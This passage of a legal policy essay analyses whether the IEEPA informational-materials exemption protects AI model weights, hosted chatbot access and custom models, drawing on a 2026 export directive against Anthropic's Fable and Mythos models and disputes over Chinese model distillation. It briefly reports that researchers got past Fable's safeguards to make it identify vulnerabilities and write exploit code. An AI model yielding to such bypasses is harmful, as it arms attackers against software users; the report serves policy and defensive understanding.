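Defenders can reply that the clause applies based on what crosses the border, not what the recipient does with it. Cookbooks and wiring diagrams are useful because people act on them, and nobody doubts that a printed copy of either is a publication. But a reader has to understand a wiring diagram before using it, whereas someone can run a model without understanding its weights.

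A 2025 Justice Department rule, issued under IEEPA, restricts sales and other transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to China and several other countries. Its narrow definition of informational materials excludes data that is technical, functional or otherwise non-expressive, which would probably exclude model weights. But the definition applies only to the data program, and courts no longer have to defer to it. The worry about exempting every database also wouldn't apply to an order restricting AI models, because the order could exempt published weights and still restrict chips, investment and hosted services.

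In a 2024 memo, the Institute for Law & AI finds "legal uncertainty" over whether sending model weights overseas falls within any of IEEPA's exceptions, and it does not resolve the question. In a separate discussion of the First Amendment, not the exemption, it suggests that the government may have a stronger case for restricting weights than other software, because weights tell a computer what to do and humans cannot read them.

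In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms in ordinary programming languages, they argue, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine rather than a person. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to protect. The precedent is weaker than they suggest. The appeals panel expressed no opinion on object code because Bernstein's case did not involve any, and the court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case.

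They also acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is itself expressive, so a court may be unable to separate function from expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s, is closer to that view. In a 2026 post about export controls on Anthropic's models, it argues that limits on access to AI raise the same free-speech concerns as limits on encryption did. It grants that AI models raise new questions, but does not discuss the exemption or analyze weights separately from the models.

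The constitutional debate matters here only if courts confine the exemption to what the First Amendment protects. A judge who agreed with Mark and Scher on every point could still find that weights are "any information". The judge could also agree with the EFF that weights are speech and still allow an export control through the proviso, as Patel did with Snuffle.

Published weights should qualify under the exemption's wording alone. They also meet the tests that OFAC and the Justice Department proposed in other disputes, because they are finished, standardized and available to everyone. The main obstacle is that a judge who feared the consequences of exempting a dangerous model would be tempted to require that exempt material be expressive.

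### Models and answers made to order

If an American company agreed to train a model for an Iranian oil firm on the firm's own data, OFAC would treat the work as a service, and *Amirnazmi* supports that view. The weights would not exist when the two signed the contract, and the company would be selling its engineers' labor along with the file. The company could argue that the finished file is information like any other, but that would protect the delivery at most, and would not obviously protect the months of work beforehand. Adapting an existing open model for the firm would raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

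Hosted access is harder to classify. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the user asks for it, and the company's computers generate it for that user alone, so it looks custom-made. Yet the company offers the same model to everyone, much as a news agency sells the same wire service to many newspapers. Much depends on whether the transaction is the subscription, when none of the answers exist yet, or the delivery of each answer, which is complete by the time it crosses the border.

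A model's answers have a better claim to be expressive than its weights do. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, as an amplified form of their own speech. They add that the First Amendment also protects listeners, a principle the Supreme Court has applied to Americans who wanted to receive foreign propaganda. An American who uses a Chinese chatbot could therefore invoke a right to read its answers, even if the chatbot has no right to speak. But that would not settle whether the exemption covers the service that produces them. The judge who declined to apply the fully-created rule to TikTok was considering videos that users shared with a mass audience, whereas most chatbot answers have only one reader.

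The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if courts side with the government on these questions, a president could use IEEPA to build a partial licensing system. Foreign companies might have to adopt safety and security measures before selling subscriptions to Americans, and American laboratories might have to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

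## Which AI controls would the exemption stop?

The exemption limits only IEEPA, so its effect on any AI control depends first on which statute the government used. In June 2026 the Trump administration used ECRA to cut off foreign access to two American AI models, so the exemption did not apply. In July, officials proposed using IEEPA against Chinese models, and the exemption would apply to those controls.

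### The Fable and Mythos directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

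On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, requiring a license before the company could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

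Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One, in ECRA, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a license because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Such an "is informed" letter binds the company immediately, without public notice. Lutnick used this rule about the intelligence services of a few countries to restrict every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Four House members asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that ECRA requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

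It was also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses a model on its servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. The user never sees the weights or source code, and Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not "release" technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce also said that remote use of software is not an export.

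One possible reply from Commerce was that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, so access amounts to release. But the EAR's rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) suggests another reply, which seems stronger. The EAR define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be a controlled export. But this argument more easily supports a control on dangerous answers than a ban on all foreign use.

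The dispute ended before a judge ruled on any of this. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time.

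### How IEEPA and ECRA treat published material

If President Trump had based the directive on IEEPA instead of the EAR, Anthropic could have invoked the Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack, and calls IEEPA an even shakier basis for the directive.

The EAR have their own exclusion for published material, in section 734.7. The essay compares it to the exemption and calls it a "plausible out" for Anthropic. That seems generous, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable widely but never published the weights, and had offered Mythos to only a few partners. The exclusion fits an open-weight model much better.

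| | IEEPA | ECRA and the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Commerce issues a rule or writes to a company |
| Foreign model entering the United States | The president can restrict it, subject to the exemption | Commerce has no direct power over the import |
| American model going abroad | The president can restrict it, subject to the exemption and its export-control proviso | Commerce can require a license if there is an export |
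| Protection for published material | A statute, which only Congress can change | A regulation, which Commerce can change |

The last row matters most to developers who publish their weights. Commerce wrote the EAR's exclusion and could withdraw it for certain models, as it once did for encryption software, but it could not withdraw the Berman Amendment's exemption.

When a user subscribes to a chatbot, its future answers do not yet exist. This helps the provider under the EAR, where potential access to technology is not a release, but it helps the government under IEEPA, where the government can invoke OFAC's rule that the exemption covers only materials fully created by the date of the transaction.

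### Legion's lawsuit

One customer invoked the exemption. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, relied on Fable and employed developers in Canada. On June 23 it sued in the federal trial court in Washington, asking the court to set the directive aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reports that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

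According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint alleges that Commerce exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. The Harvard Law Review essay cites paragraphs 80 to 84 of the complaint for the argument that Fable and its answers are informational materials, a position the essay finds arguable.

But Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA. If ECRA authorized the directive, the exemption was irrelevant, and if ECRA did not, Legion could win without it. The claim would have mattered mainly if the government's lawyers had fallen back on IEEPA to fill a gap in ECRA. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The government's lawyers therefore never had to decide whether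 to invoke IEEPA, and the court never ruled on whether a hosted model or its answers qualify for the exemption.

### Proposals against Chinese models after Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its American rivals. Moonshot published the weights on July 27. American officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot denied it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made Fable an unlikely source. The public had been able to use Fable for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 came out.

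Officials floated measures including an IEEPA emergency to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on using them in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for covert, large-scale distillation, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". At the same time, the White House defended open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

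The Berman Amendment does not limit the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to export to, because the list is based on ECRA. Experience suggests that Americans could still use a Chinese laboratory's models after it was listed, although Axios reports that a listing would "effectively cut off" their access. Commerce listed the Chinese company Zhipu in January 2025, yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. Hugging Face, an American site that hosts AI models, used another Zhipu model in 2026 to investigate a break-in. A listing can deprive a laboratory of American chips, but downloading the laboratory's weights does not export anything to it.

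Keeping a foreign model out of the country therefore requires a different power, and IEEPA is the obvious candidate. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for using it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. When the company banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. The essay argues that companies cannot deter this alone, because the laboratories gain a great deal at almost no risk, and that some of the abilities they copy may reach the Chinese military.

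The essay proposes escalating gradually, so that the laboratories have a reason to stop. The Commerce Department would first put them on the Entity List. The president would then declare an IEEPA emergency over distillation, bar American cloud companies from renting the laboratories computing power for training, and freeze the assets of people who ran the campaigns. He would freeze the laboratories' own assets and forbid Americans to deal with them only if those measures failed. The essay concedes that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

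*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it a "clear abuse" to use national security law to protect a company's intellectual property. It proposes sending intellectual property complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing products, and requiring safety tests for every capable model, Chinese or American. The objection is strong where the only harm is lost revenue, but weaker where the government can show that copied abilities help a foreign military. The commission may also be a poor substitute for national security controls, because it is unsettled whether a model's outputs are trade secrets.

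The exemption would stop little of the sanctions proposal, because computing power and executives' bank accounts are not informational materials. Even a full ban on dealing with Moonshot would probably leave Americans free to download weights it had already published. That would fit the White House's stated aim of punishing theft without closing off open models, but it would not satisfy officials who want to keep Kimi K3 itself out of the country.

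Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that Commerce could use its program on foreign information and communications technology to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models. Commerce used that program in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. But the program rests on the same 2019 IEEPA emergency as the failed TikTok order, so changing agencies would not avoid the exemption. According to the essay, published test results would help a ban survive in court. They would help against a claim that the ban was arbitrary, but some could support a challenge under the exemption. Government testers found that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and a court could treat a ban based partly on that finding as an attempt to control information.

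### One order, five prohibitions

Suppose the president declared an emergency over Chinese AI and issued an IEEPA order against one developer, barring Americans from five activities.

| Prohibited activity | Does the exemption protect it? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Reading the developer's technical report | Yes | Very firm |
| (b) Downloading its free weights | Probably | Moderately firm |
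| (c) Hosting those weights in a US cloud | Somewhat more likely than not | Weak |
| (d) Paying for its chatbot app | Could go either way | Weak |
| (e) Commissioning a custom model | Probably not, at least for the work | Fairly firm |

The exemption applies less clearly to the weights than to the report, because no court has decided whether exempt material must be expressive and, if so, whether weights are expressive.

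A ban on hosting is harder to challenge because the weights are already in the United States, so the cloud company has to rely on the exemption's protection against regulating imports "indirectly". The TikTok rulings help the company, but TikTok's hosts carried videos to and from other countries, while an American company can run a downloaded model without any further contact with China. The company's best argument is that a hosting ban would make the right to download Kimi K3 useless to most Americans, because few people could run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters themselves.

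A large host might also need a contract with the developer. Kimi K3's license requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Paying for permission to use finished weights looks like buying informational material, which the exemption allows. If the agreement also included technical support, the government could ban the support as a service.

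A chatbot app sends prompts to China and returns answers. Both are usually text, so the user can cite the TikTok rulings to argue that banning payment indirectly restricts information. The government can answer that a subscriber is buying a computing service that generates each reply on request. OFAC already takes a similar view of some software in its Russia sanctions, which cover certain "cloud-based services".

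The president's stated reasons could decide a case this close. An order aimed only at keeping companies' secrets off Chinese servers would be easier to defend than one also aimed at propaganda, at least before a judge who considers purpose. The 2024 statute on foreign-controlled apps is not an easy substitute for such an order, because an ordinary chatbot may not count as an app on which users share content.

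For the custom model, OFAC's fully-created rule and *Amirnazmi* favor the government, except perhaps on the delivery of the finished file.

### The proviso's outdated reference

The export-control proviso matters when Americans send a model abroad. If an IEEPA order barred them from sending weights to a sanctioned Chinese laboratory, the government could argue that the proviso withdraws the exemption. But the proviso refers to materials "otherwise controlled for export" under two sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress has repealed.

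Read literally, that part of the proviso no longer removes anything from the exemption, because nobody can control an export under a repealed section. Congress repealed the two sections in the same law that enacted ECRA, and it could have updated the reference. Under this reading, Commerce could still require licenses for dangerous exports under ECRA, but the president could not also restrict them under IEEPA.

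Another reading relies on the canon Bernstein invoked in 1997. If Congress copied the two sections into the proviso as they stood, they remain part of it despite their later repeal. A court would then ask whether the old sections would have allowed the control. National security controls on weights might well meet that test, but a foreign policy control would have to promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism.

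The government would probably prefer to read the reference to the 1979 Act as a reference to ECRA, its successor. Bernstein's case gives this reading some support, because the court applied the proviso even though the 1979 Act had lapsed. But the situation was different then, because Congress might still have renewed the Act, which it has since repealed.

In a case about a dangerous model, a judge would probably choose one of the readings that keep the proviso in effect, because it is hard to believe Congress meant to drop a national security limit without saying so. A criminal defendant would have a better chance with the literal reading, because courts sometimes resolve real doubts about a penal statute in the defendant's favor.

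Under all three readings, the proviso applies only to materials that are "otherwise controlled". In May 2025, Commerce abandoned the rule that would have put model weights on its control list, and published weights generally fall outside the EAR. To use the proviso against a particular model, the government would first have to control it under export law, perhaps with another letter like Lutnick's.

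### Bills that would change the answer

The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 House bill meant to give Commerce clearer power over exports of AI systems, would have replaced the proviso's reference to the 1979 Act with one to ECRA. Commerce could then have removed the exemption's protection for exporting a model by bringing the model under ECRA. Congress did not enact the bill. The government's opponents can cite it as a sign that the proviso needs amending, though the bill's supporters may only have wanted to update an outdated reference.

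The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would bypass the exemption by strengthening ECRA. It would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote use of technology that the EAR already control. Commerce would then have a much better basis for a directive like the one against Fable, but only if it first established that the EAR cover the model.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to identify foreign organizations that copy American models, and allow the president to freeze their property under IEEPA. The essay warns that such a freeze would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The Berman Amendment would answer some of these questions. Unless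 the final law said otherwise, IEEPA's existing limits would apply, so companies could probably still download published weights but might have to stop buying support from the models' developers.
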